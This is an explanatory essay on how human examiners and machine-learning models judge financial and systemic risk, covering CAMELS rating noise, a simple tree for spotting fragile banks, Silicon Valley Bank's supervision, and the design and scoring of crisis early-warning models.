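# Human and Machine Judgement in Financial Risk Assessment, and How Supervisors Should Oversee It

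## What financial risk assessment is and who carries it out

Financial risk assessment means judging where losses may arise in the financial system, how likely they are and how much damage they would do. A loan officer does this for one borrower, and a bank's risk managers do it for everything the bank has lent or invested. Supervisors, the public authorities that check whether banks and other financial firms are sound, do it for each firm they oversee. Central banks and a few specialised bodies, such as the European Systemic Risk Board, do it for the system as a whole.

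Until recently, the people in these jobs made most of the judgements themselves, with help from statistical models. In *Cyborg supervision*, a 2018 speech on how the Bank of England supervises firms, James Proudman examined the apparent tension between the Bank's reliance mainly on human judgement and its growing investment in automation and machine learning. Since then, people have also begun to use language models, which take in and produce ordinary text. Whether machines judge financial risk better than people, and what a person adds by checking a machine's answer, both depend a good deal on what is being judged.

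Financial stability analysis means assessing whether the financial system as a whole could keep working through a shock. The European Central Bank's page *Financial stability and macroprudential policy* similarly describes stability as a condition in which banks, markets and the infrastructure behind them can withstand shocks and the unravelling of financial imbalances. A system can be stable even if banks fail and share prices collapse, so long as people can still make payments and borrow.

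Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the economy. The standard definition comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments after the crisis that began in 2007. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. A fall in property prices counts if it weakens banks enough that they lend less, but not if it only makes owners poorer and so cuts their spending.

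Applying the definition is harder. Most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance in 2009, and the three bodies offered size, interconnectedness and the lack of a substitute as criteria but said that assessments would need "a high degree of judgment". One reason is that systemic importance depends on the state of the economy. A minor lender's failure that might go unnoticed in a good year may set off a general loss of confidence in a bad one. Another reason is that very precise criteria would encourage firms to game them. The lack of an agreed list of right answers to learn from is an early obstacle to training a machine on the task.

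### One bank and the whole system

Suppose a mid-sized bank has let its property loans grow from 30% to 45% of its lending in three years. (The bank and its figures are invented.) A supervisor taking the microprudential view looks at this bank alone and asks whether it could absorb the losses if borrowers stopped paying.

The BIS's *Macroprudential frameworks* (2014) identifies two faults in relying on that view. It sets the same standards for firms however much damage their failure would do, like a single speed limit for trucks and cars. It also sets them without regard to the state of the system, like a speed limit that ignores traffic. Property prices and credit conditions depend on what banks do collectively, but the view assumes that they are "exogenous", meaning that they do not. Our bank becomes safer if it sells buildings it has repossessed, but if thirty banks sell at once, prices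 fall and all thirty may end up weaker.

A macroprudential assessment covers the thirty banks together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* pointed out in April 2025 that system-wide risk can build up even where authorities keep each firm's own risks well under control, because it can come from the way firms behave collectively. The 2009 guidance also warned that individually small institutions can matter as a cluster if they get into distress at the same time.

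An analyst of the whole system would look for sources of systemic risk. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) sorts these into five categories, and property lending can involve all of them. The banks fund long loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at once (liquidity mismatch). They face the same property market (common exposure) and owe each other money (interconnectedness). A few firms may provide a service, such as clearing payments, that nobody else could quickly take over. The banks and their borrowers also have far more debt than money of their own (leverage), so a modest fall in prices can wipe out a large share of what they own outright.

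### The four steps of a judgement

To assess a single bank, the supervisor sends a member of its staff, called an examiner, to inspect it. The examiner starts by gathering loan records, valuations, rents, vacancy rates and the minutes of the lending committee. Some important information, called soft information, does not fit in a spreadsheet. For example, the examiner may find that the head of lending cannot explain why the bank relaxed its terms last spring.

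The examiner then weighs the good signs against the bad, for example by deciding how much large down payments by borrowers offset fast growth in one kind of loan. Two competent examiners with the same file can disagree on this without either making a mistake.

The examiner then reaches a view, ideally with a number and a time period, such as a 10% chance that property losses will consume a fifth of the bank's capital within two years. It helps to separate the vulnerability from the trigger. The vulnerability is the weakness that has built up over time, in this case the pile of property loans, and the trigger is the event that turns it into a crisis, such as a jump in interest rates or the bankruptcy of a large tenant. An examiner can often describe the vulnerability quite well but have almost no idea when the trigger will come.

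The last step is to act on the view. The supervisor may require more capital, cap new property lending, visit more often or leave the bank alone. The choice also depends on other considerations, such as the consequences of being wrong and the supervisor's legal powers. An analyst of the whole system follows the same steps with data from many banks, and can also use tools that apply to all of them at once.

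### What the machines take in and give out

A machine can take over any of these steps, and kinds of machine differ mainly in which steps they take over. Cecchetti and colleagues treat AI as a broad family, including plain algorithms, which are fixed sets of rules, and machine learning, in which a program infers patterns from existing data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

Credit-scoring models use facts about a borrower, such as income, debts and payment history, to produce a score or a probability of default. Early-warning models work on a larger scale, using figures such as credit growth and house prices to estimate the probability of a crisis or of market stress within a set period. They have very few past crises to learn from, whereas credit-scoring models can learn from a great many past loans. Both kinds of model help weigh the evidence and produce a number that can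 serve as the risk assessment or as part of it.

Language models take in text and produce text. For our bank, a language model could go through ten years of committee minutes and valuation reports, pick out each passage that shows the bank loosening its terms, and draft the examiner's memo. It can therefore help gather information, which people mostly have to do themselves when they use statistical models, and it can also produce its own assessment.

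An agent goes on to the fourth step. A language model with tools can send a query to the bank, change a lending limit or place a trade. Agents need not involve language. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulates financial decisions with two AI architectures. One is Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, reserves the term AI for systems of this sort. He thinks of AI as a rational maximising agent that supplies numbers, gives recommendations and makes decisions, and he keeps it separate from machine learning and traditional statistics. His usage is narrower than most people's, but it makes the distinction that matters for a supervisor, between producing an estimate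 and acting on it.

A traditional algorithm gives the same answer every time it runs on the same problem, but language models are probabilistic, as Cecchetti and colleagues note, and can give different answers to the same query.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Danielsson distinguishes three degrees of human involvement, which is a separate matter from how capable the machine is. With a human in the loop, the machine assists and a person makes every decision. For example, the model flags our bank, and an examiner decides whether to raise its capital requirement. With a human on the loop, the machine operates while a person watches and can intervene, so the requirement would rise automatically unless the examiner stopped it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts alone.

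According to Danielsson, humans were largely in the loop in many domains of finance in late 2025, but the industry was moving toward having them on the loop. He also thinks that a promise always to keep a human in the loop is usually not credible where automation would save a lot of money. He bases this on incentives, which are real, but does not measure how often such promises have been broken. Rules on human oversight rely heavily on these categories, which describe who has the formal power to decide but not how much thought goes into the decision, so an examiner who approves two hundred recommendations in a morning still counts as in the loop.

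### Missed crises and false alarms

Risk assessors can fail to warn of a crisis (a missed crisis) or warn of one that doesn't come (a false alarm). Early-warning models produce a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both errors unless the model is perfect.

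Because crises are rare, catching most of them can mean accepting many more false alarms than correct warnings. Danielsson puts their frequency at one in 43 years. At that rate, a model that never warned of anything would be right about 98% of the time, so plain accuracy is a nearly useless score here. Suppose instead that a model catches eight crises in ten and gives a false alarm in one calm year in ten. Over 430 years, with ten crisis years and 420 calm ones, it would warn correctly eight times and wrongly 42 times, so fewer than one in six of its warnings would be right.

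Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm missed crises and false alarms do. A country can lose years of growth to a missed crisis, and far less to an unnecessary capital requirement. But false alarms also reduce trust in whoever raises them, so people may ignore later warnings.

### Bias and noise

Many judgements in this field are estimates of a quantity, and for these there is a more informative way to break down error. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case. Suppose $n$ examiners give estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a true value $\theta$, and their average is $\bar{x}$. A common measure of their total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the truth, and it splits exactly in two:

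$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\theta)^2 \;=\; (\bar{x}-\theta)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the noise, measured as a variance. Each error equals $(x_i-\bar{x})+(\bar{x}-\theta)$. Squaring this and averaging over the errors gives these two terms plus a cross term, which is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

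Suppose five examiners estimate what share of our bank's property loans would turn into losses in a severe downturn. They answer 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10%. The downturn comes, and the share is 10%. The average estimate was 7%, so the bias is −3 points and its square is 9. The estimates lie 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points from their average, and the squares of these distances add up to 20, so the noise is 20/5 = 4. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the noise, 9 + 4 = 13. Averaging the squares of the five errors also gives 13.

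If a conventional model that returns 6% every time replaced the five examiners, the noise would drop to zero, but the bias would be −4 and the mean squared error would rise to 16. The model would be less accurate than the examiners despite being perfectly consistent. Averaging the examiners' answers would work better, because it would remove the noise and keep the bias at −3, leaving a mean squared error of 9.

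There is a practical catch. A supervisor can measure noise at any time by giving the same file to several examiners, or to a language model several times over. Measuring bias requires the truth, and for a crisis the truth arrives late or never. An organisation that improves what it can measure will therefore tend to reduce noise first, and may not notice if bias grows meanwhile. (When the forecast concerns a yes-or-no event, error also has a third component, the element of chance in the event itself, which no judge can remove.)

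### Minds or machines

Buckmann, Haldane and Hüser (2021), in *Comparing minds and machines*, asked whether human or artificial intelligence is better for financial stability. Andy Haldane had been the Bank of England's chief economist, and the other two worked there. The three compared several aspects of how people and machines make decisions, and used the differences to explain why new techniques had spread through markets, regulation and supervision. They also proposed partnerships that would combine the strengths of both and might reduce systemic risk.

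According to Central Banking's *Haldane warns against blind trust in AIs*, they see machines' advantages as the ability to process large datasets quickly and, in some situations, without bias. Buckmann and colleagues cite research on the role of sentiment in credit origination, and a scoring model has no moods. But moods that vary from day to day and from officer to officer mostly produce noise, in the terms used above, rather than bias. AI outputs also inherit the biases of their training data, as Cecchetti and colleagues observe.

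The three insisted that AI systems should neither be responsible for firms' risk management nor supervise firms autonomously. Danielsson's work gives two reasons to agree. First, crises are rare and each is unique in its details, so models have the least data on the events that matter most, a problem he calls "wrong way risk". Second, a machine has to be told what to aim for. That is possible for a single bank, whose rulebook is known and fairly stable, but the practical objectives for the whole system are mostly unknown, and in the worst crises nobody knows them until the crisis is under way.

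People also have little data on crises. A supervisor may live through one serious crisis in a career, while a model can at least draw on the records of all of them. If people do have an advantage in a crisis, it must come from something other than experience of crises, perhaps soft information or analogies with other fields. A comparison from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, cannot establish how large that advantage still is over the models of late 2026.

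The point about objectives has held up better. When a government has a single weekend to choose between rescuing a bank's depositors and sparing its taxpayers, more data will not settle the choice. Someone with the authority to decide has to make it, and a model does not gain that authority by becoming more capable.

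## How human analysts and bank examiners judge risk

Examiners in the United States give each bank a set of scores called CAMELS ratings. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. An examiner scores each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then gives the bank a composite score on the same scale. A composite of 1 or 2 means the bank is healthy, while a 3 or worse brings much stricter supervision. Regulators keep these ratings for thousands of banks over many years, so researchers can study in unusual detail how experts judge risk.

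### What people can find out and imagine

Examiners can base much of a bank's earnings and asset-quality scores on its accounts, but the management score depends far more on soft information. According to *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation tells examiners to consider how well the board oversees the bank, whether it can plan for risks and respond to them, and whether one person dominates. Regulatory returns do not record these things. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020) reviews the theory of why supervision exists and concludes that it serves both to use soft information and to make sure that banks follow the rules.

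People also connect facts into causal stories. Take the invented mid-sized bank from the previous section, whose head of lending could not explain why the bank had relaxed its terms. Suppose the examiner then learns that the lending team's bonuses depend on the volume of new loans. Together, these facts suggest that the bonuses are causing the bank to lower its standards, and that standards will keep slipping for as long as the scheme lasts, even if few borrowers are behind on their payments this year. A model with data only on late payments could not reach that conclusion. But causal stories can mislead, because each extra detail makes a story more vivid while making it less likely that every part is true.

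Analysts can also use a causal story to think through an event that has never happened. An analyst who understands how a bank funds itself can work out what would follow if the funding stopped. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) places financial crises under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The odds of a systemic crisis next year, unlike those of a dice roll, can't be known because so many unpredictable factors matter. Imagining disasters doesn't reveal their odds, and the analyst still has to decide which few deserve the supervisor's time.

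### A rule with four questions

Under that kind of uncertainty, people often fall back on heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. Psychologists disagree about how well heuristics work. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* recounts how Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that they can lead to systematic errors. For example, people often start from an irrelevant number and adjust too little. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that simple rules can give better answers than elaborate ones when the world is uncertain or data are scarce.

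Gigerenzer was one of Aikman's co-authors, who came from the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. They built a fast-and-frugal tree for spotting fragile banks. Such a tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to every question ends the matter. Theirs uses figures from the end of 2006 for large banks in many countries:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? This is the bank's core capital, mostly shareholders' money, divided by its total assets. If it is below the line, the bank gets a red flag and the assessment stops, because a bank with so thin a cushion can absorb few losses.
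2. Is the market-based capital ratio below 16.8%? This is the bank's stock-market value divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The leverage ratio treats a cautious mortgage and a reckless one alike, and this second ratio partly makes up for that. A bank below the line gets a red flag.
3. Is wholesale funding below $177 billion? Wholesale funding comes from other financial firms and from markets, and it tends to flee faster than households' deposits. A bank below the line gets a green flag, on the grounds that most liquidity crises start with this kind of money.
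4. Is the loan-to-deposit ratio above 1.4? A bank above the line has lent more than $1.40 for each dollar of retail deposits, so it is paying for loans it cannot quickly sell with money that may leave. It gets a red flag, and any other bank gets a green one.

The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed a rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% and so got a red flag at the first question. Its other capital ratio and its loan-to-deposit ratio looked healthy. A regression, which weighs all the figures together, might have let these offset the low leverage ratio and given a weaker warning. The tree failed in the case of Wachovia, an American bank. Wachovia passed the first two questions, with a leverage ratio of 5.6% and a market-based ratio of 20.4%. It had too much wholesale funding to get a green flag at the third question, but got one at the fourth because its loan-to-deposit ratio was 1.21. None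 of the four questions covers subprime mortgage exposures, which were large at Wachovia and helped bring it down.

Across the whole sample, the tree gave red flags to 82% of the banks that failed in the crisis and 50% of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone, with about the same cut-off, caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged only 35% of the survivors. The tree's three extra questions therefore catch 8 more of every 100 failures but wrongly flag 15 more of every 100 survivors. They are worth including only if a percentage point of caught failures matters nearly twice as much as a percentage point of false alarms, a weighting many supervisors would accept after 2008.

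These figures overstate how well the tree performs, because Aikman and colleagues set its thresholds using the same banks on which they scored it. They also ran a stricter test, fitting versions of the tree to a random 70% of the banks, scoring them on the other 30%, and repeating this 1,000 times. The trees did about as well as a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, with the same inputs. The regression did better than the computer-built trees when the inputs included wholesale funding and tended to do worse when they did not. The tree whose order the researchers chose by economic reasoning did slightly better than the computer-built ones. These results come from a single crisis, and the researchers call them preliminary.

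### Why fewer facts can give a better forecast

It seems odd that throwing information away could do no harm, let alone help. The explanation resembles the split between bias and noise in the previous section, but it applies to a model that its builders could have fitted to many different samples:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{chance}$$

Bias and chance mean much the same as before, and variance is how much the prediction would change if the builders had drawn a different sample. A flexible model with many adjustable parts usually has low bias, but with few cases to learn from, the parts adjust to quirks of those cases and the variance grows. A simple rule has more bias but hardly any variance, so its total error can be lower when data are few.

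Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with 30 noisy observations of London's daily temperature over a year. A curve with many parameters fits those 30 points best, but a much smoother degree-3 polynomial best predicts the rest of the year. Even a degree-2 polynomial, which is too simple to be right, predicts better than a degree-10 one. They also cite research showing that, for investors with 25 assets, calculating the best split from past returns outperforms an equal split only with more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data.

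Their example closest to bank supervision concerns capital rules. Under one international approach, a bank estimates from recent experience how likely its borrowers are to default, and a formula turns this estimate into required capital. In a simulation based on default records from 1920 to 2011, with estimates drawn from the previous five years, losses exceeded capital ten times as often as the rules were meant to allow. Required capital fell during calm years, as the last bad episode dropped out of the data, and was too low when defaults returned. Under simple fixed requirements, losses on the portfolio as a whole never exceeded capital, but the requirements were about 50% higher. For the riskiest loans, the estimate-based approach did better. Simple rules have an advantage mainly when bad years are rare and clustered, as financial crises tend to be.

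A spreadsheet can apply the four questions too, so simple rules are not a human speciality. In William Grove's tally of 136 comparisons between algorithms and experts in medicine and psychiatry, reported in Behavioral Scientist, the algorithm won 63, the expert won 8 and the other 65 were ties. Many of the winning algorithms were simple sums or regressions, and they did better partly because they were more consistent. Nine radiologists who judged the same stomach ulcers twice contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. Most such comparisons took place in stable conditions with a fair amount of data, so they are weaker evidence about crises. People contribute to a rule like the tree by choosing which questions belong in it and by noticing when, as with Wachovia, something outside it matters more.

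### The same bank under different examiners

State and federal regulators take turns examining each state-chartered bank in America. The schedule is fixed in advance, so neither can choose the easier cases, which makes comparing their ratings close to a natural experiment. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal regulators downgraded banks about twice as often as state regulators. Banks were more likely to get into severe distress later if their state regulator had been more lenient than the federal one, so at least some of the leniency was a mistake. The researchers traced the gap to how much each regulator cared about the local economy, and to differences in staff and funding. They found no support for the idea that state examiners go easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. The comparison is weakest for troubled banks, where the stakes are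 highest, because the rotation stops for them (Tomy, 2026).

*Noisy Experts?* follows individual examiners instead of agencies. It covers 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Agarwal and colleagues first built a formula that predicts a bank's composite rating from its accounts, its state and the date. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. Call the difference $d$:

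$$d = s + e$$

Here $s$ is the soft information about the bank and $e$ is the examiner's own error. A single examination cannot separate the two. But rotation gives the examiners in a state roughly the same mix of banks, so over many examinations $s$ should average out to about zero. If an examiner's average $d$ stays well above zero, that examiner is simply harsh. (A harsh examiner is biased as an individual, but a bank that may draw either a harsh examiner or a lenient one faces noise.)

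Examiners' average harshness had a standard deviation of 0.135 rating points, after correction for the small number of examinations per person, against 0.66 for all ratings in the sample. Differences of this size can move a bank across the border between 2 and 3, which matters a great deal. In a simulation, 4.2% of banks that deserved a 2 got a 3 or worse because of the examiner, and another 5.0% got a 1. In the actual data, 6.7% of banks with a 2 moved to a 3 at the next examination and 9.0% moved to a 1. Agarwal and colleagues infer that changes of examiner could explain most changes of rating. The simulation relies on an assumption about how many banks lie close to a border, so "most" is a rough estimate. The gap between federal and state examiners averaged only 0.07 points in this sample, and harshness varied as much within each group as in the whole sample.

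Sometimes both agencies examine a bank at the same time and write separate reports, which gives a more direct measure of disagreement. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025) reports that the agencies gave different composite ratings in 28% of these cases and different management ratings in 31%.

Disagreement about management also contributes the most to disagreement about the composite. Examiners choose how to weight the six components, and on average they give management 49% of the weight, asset quality 15% and capital 12%. Psychologists have found that people trust face-to-face impressions too much, which may partly explain the heavy weight on management. Examiners also differ in their weights, so two of them can agree on every component and still disagree on the composite. Suppose both score management 3 and everything else 2. With a 30% weight on management, the composite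 is 2.3, which rounds to a healthy 2. With a 55% weight, it is 2.55, which rounds to an unsatisfactory 3.

When a rating was one point worse purely because of the examiner, the bank's capital ratio rose within a year by 24% of the typical level, and its loan growth fell by almost ten percentage points. In states where ratings were harder to predict, banks held more capital and lent less than similar banks elsewhere, apparently as a precaution against an unlucky rating. Repullo counts that caution as a possible benefit of noise, but a supervisor who wants banks to hold more capital can usually ask for it directly.

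### Pay, reputation and consensus

Loan officers' pay can depend on the loans they approve, a pressure that bank examiners mostly don't face. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, a 2015 experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper that Buckmann and colleagues cite, had experienced loan officers at Indian banks assess real past loan applications under different pay schemes. When pay depended on how the loans turned out, officers examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. More permissive schemes changed which loans officers approved and also led them to rate the same loans as less risky. Asking these officers for their honest opinion would not correct the problem, because they probably already believed their ratings.

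American bank examiners are civil servants whose salaries don't depend on the results of the banks they examine, but they still have reputations to protect. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) presents a theoretical model of an expert who can either tell a client what to do or add a condition under which to do it. The condition is useful only if the expert is competent, so adding it lets the client find out whether the expert is competent, and an expert with something to lose may prefer to leave it out. For a supervisor, writing "this bank will need new capital if vacancies pass 12%" is more useful than writing "property lending is a concern", but it is also riskier because anyone can check it later.

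The same worry about reputation can delay poor ratings. Tomy discusses evidence that CAMELS ratings predict bank failures, but only about a year ahead. This may mean that supervisors are well informed, but Tomy suggests another explanation, that they protect their reputations by giving a 5, the worst rating, only once outsiders can already see that the bank will fail. Predicting failure a year ahead is not very impressive in any case, since simple accounting ratios have long predicted bankruptcies over short horizons.

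Consensus drafting also filters out information. If the five examiners in the previous section, whose estimates ran from 4 to 10%, have to agree on one memo, it will probably give a figure of about 7%. The reader won't learn that one examiner expected 10%, the figure that proved right, or what that examiner's reasons were. If the most senior person speaks first, the others may shift their estimates towards that person's, and the group may lose even the benefit of averaging. It takes very little effort to write down individual estimates before the meeting and report their range.

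### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 was the third-largest bank failure in American history by assets, according to Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, most of them far above the insured limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, which left the bank vulnerable. The trigger was its announcement on March 8 of a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day.

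Examiners had foreseen much of this. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. According to the review, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. At the time, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and staff were still preparing an enforcement agreement they had begun the previous summer.

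Judged by the four steps of a judgement, examiners gathered much of the right information, gave it too little weight and acted too late. They rated the bank's governance as satisfactory through 2021 despite repeatedly observing weak risk management. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. These interviews are imperfect evidence, and weaker than the dates, because people who have just missed a large failure have a reason to blame their instructions. Demanding more proof also has a predictable drawback when a risk is growing, because the best proof that depositors will run comes only once they have started to.

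### When a departure from the formula adds information

Although examiners disagree this much, their discretion carries some information that a formula would miss. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the discretionary part of a rating, the $d$ above, predicts trouble that the accounts don't yet show. A bad rating makes a bank more careful, which can prevent the trouble that the rating correctly predicted. They therefore looked at how loans made before the examination performed over the next quarter. Banks with harsher ratings than the formula predicted went on to have more bad loans. Actual ratings also forecast better than the formula did.

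However, examiners who often strayed far from the formula predicted no better than those who stayed close to it. Repullo thinks this claim needs toning down because the statistical difference between the groups is only marginal. He adds that soft information is a noisy signal, so nobody can clearly separate the soft information in a judgement from the noise. That is a fair objection to the equation above, but it doesn't show that examiners who used more discretion predicted any better.

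Departures seem most useful when the examiner knows something the accounts leave out. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied confidential ratings of American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, from 2005 to 2023. A benchmark built from earlier ratings, accounts and market data explained 70–80% of the variation, and ratings departed from it more where examiners had better access to private information. *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, 2026), a summary of a conference that a banking lobby co-hosted, also lists on-site examinations and physical closeness to the bank as sources of more informative ratings. Tomy warns that the unexplained 20–30% overstates what examiners add, because it also contains random error and any public facts the benchmark omits.

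A middle course is to let examiners score the components freely but fix the weights. When Agarwal and colleagues cut the weight on management from 49% to 29%, the new composite predicted the performance of existing loans slightly better than the real one did. It was slightly worse at predicting the next examiner's rating, perhaps because that examiner starts from the last rating. A revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), still recommends moderate limits. Republican members of a House committee and witnesses for the banking industry have gone further, calling for regulators to curtail or even abolish the management score, according to American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*.

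Silicon Valley Bank is a difficult case for both proposals. Before its collapse, examiners gave it a 3 for management and a 2 for every other component, and they weighted management heavily enough to make the composite a 3. With the 29% weight on management, the same scores average 2.29, which rounds to a healthy 2. Without the management score, every remaining component is a 2. One bank does not overturn a result from thousands of examinations, but fixed weights would have removed a correct warning here, so a supervisor who adopts them needs another way for examiners to raise concerns about management alone.

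## How machine-learning models predict crises from numbers

An examiner can ask a banker why the bank relaxed its lending rules. An early-warning model for a whole country has only numbers to go on, such as how fast borrowing is growing and how long-term interest rates compare with short-term ones. In return, it can compare this year's numbers with those that came before dozens of past crises in many countries. Economists built such models for decades with ordinary regressions. Since the late 2010s many have tried machine learning instead, and they disagree about whether the forecasts have improved. (Models that read text are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

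### A table of country-years

The models learn from a table with one row for each country and year. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) starts with 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016, or 2,499 rows. Ninety of these were crisis years, in which bank runs or heavy losses from defaults led to public intervention, bankruptcies or forced mergers.

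The researchers labelled the two years before each crisis as "pre-crisis" and trained their models to recognise those years, because recognising a crisis that is already known is of little use. They deleted the crisis year and the four years after it, when an economy is still recovering and its figures look neither calm nor pre-crisis. They also left out the world wars, the years 1933 to 1939 and any row with a missing figure. These exclusions removed half the table. Of the remaining 1,249 rows, 95 were pre-crisis, from only 49 crises.

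Warnings have to come early enough for supervisors to act, but earlier warnings are harder to get right. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) uses a window of five to twelve quarters before a crisis, which leaves at least a year for a measure such as a higher capital requirement to take effect. Bluwstein and colleagues found that all their models became less accurate when they extended the window to three or four years.

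Bluwstein and colleagues gave each row twelve inputs, mostly changes over two years, because the level of debt in 1880 is a poor guide to what is normal in 2010. Two kinds of input mattered most: the growth of credit (loans to households and businesses) relative to GDP, and the slope of the yield curve (the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate). In pre-crisis years, credit had grown by 6.6% of GDP over two years, compared with 2.1% in calm years. The slope is usually positive, but it averaged −0.3 percentage points in pre-crisis years, compared with 0.9 in calm ones. For both measures, the researchers also included the average of all the other countries as a "global" input.

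### From one tree to a forest

The traditional model is the logistic regression, or logit. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Fast credit growth adds the same amount to the sum whether the yield curve is steep or flat, unless the modeller thinks to add a term that combines the two.

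A decision tree finds combinations without that help. It resembles the four-question tree for fragile banks in the previous section, except that a computer chooses the questions and may choose many more. The algorithm searches the inputs for the question that best separates pre-crisis rows from calm ones, such as whether credit grew by more than 5% of GDP, then repeats the search within each resulting group. The answers for a new country-year place it in a final group, and the share of pre-crisis rows in that group becomes its probability of crisis. A tree with too many questions can overfit, because its final groups hold only a row or two each and its probabilities then reflect individual past cases instead of a general pattern.

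An ensemble reduces this danger by averaging many different trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on a random resample of the rows and considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each question. Extremely randomised trees use all the rows but also draw cut-offs at random and keep the best one. Bluwstein and colleagues grew 1,000 trees for each ensemble.

If each of $n$ trees makes predictions with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

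$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding trees shrinks only the part divided by $n$, so a thousand trees that make the same mistakes are hardly better than one. Beutel and colleagues suspect that crisis data make it hard to grow trees that differ enough. Data from neighbouring quarters are similar, and many countries had their crisis in 2008, so different resamples contain much the same events.

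### Testing on unseen years

A model's score on its own training data is almost no guide to how well it will forecast. Researchers therefore test it on rows they held back from training, which they can choose in two ways.

In cross-validation, researchers divide the rows at random into, say, five groups, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested it on every group. This lets them use every crisis as a test, which is valuable when the data include only 49 crises. But the model's predictions for 1907 may then rely on training data from later years, such as 2008.

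In a recursive test, the model trains only on the past, forecasts the next period, and then trains again with one more period of data. A central bank would use the model in the same way. For a forecast in early 2006, Beutel and colleagues could generally train only on data up to early 2003, because nobody in 2006 knew yet whether a crisis would follow later observations within three years.

### Where to set the alarm

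Two rates measure the trade-off between missed crises and false alarms. The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis rows that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of calm rows that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen pre-crisis row has a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives two pre-crisis rows scores of 30% and 8%, and four calm rows scores of 20%, 6%, 5% and 2%, the pre-crisis row has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

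The AUC covers all thresholds, including many that no supervisor would choose. To pick one, Beutel and colleagues used a loss function with a weight $\mu$ for how much the policymaker minds missing a crisis:

$$L = \mu\cdot\frac{\text{missed pre-crisis rows}}{\text{all pre-crisis rows}}+(1-\mu)\cdot\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all calm rows}}$$

They then compared this loss with that of a policymaker who ignores the model and either always or never raises the alarm:

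$$U = 1-\frac{L}{\min(\mu,\,1-\mu)}$$

This "relative usefulness" is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that is no better than ignoring it, and negative for one that is worse. Their best logit missed 15 of 60 pre-crisis quarters and gave false alarms in 35 of 241 calm ones. With $\mu=0.5$, the loss is 0.5 × 0.250 + 0.5 × 0.145 = 0.198, and the usefulness is 1 − 0.198/0.5, or about 0.60. Raising $\mu$ to 0.6 lowered the best threshold from a probability of 9.1% to 7.0%. The model then missed only 9 pre-crisis quarters but gave 63 false alarms.

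### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 4% of country-years precede a crisis, which is what a two-year window and a crisis every fifty years would give. A model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of calm years. In 1,000 country-years, 40 precede a crisis and 960 are calm, so the model gives 32 correct alarms and 192 false ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.04}{0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.96}=\frac{0.032}{0.224}\approx 14\%$$

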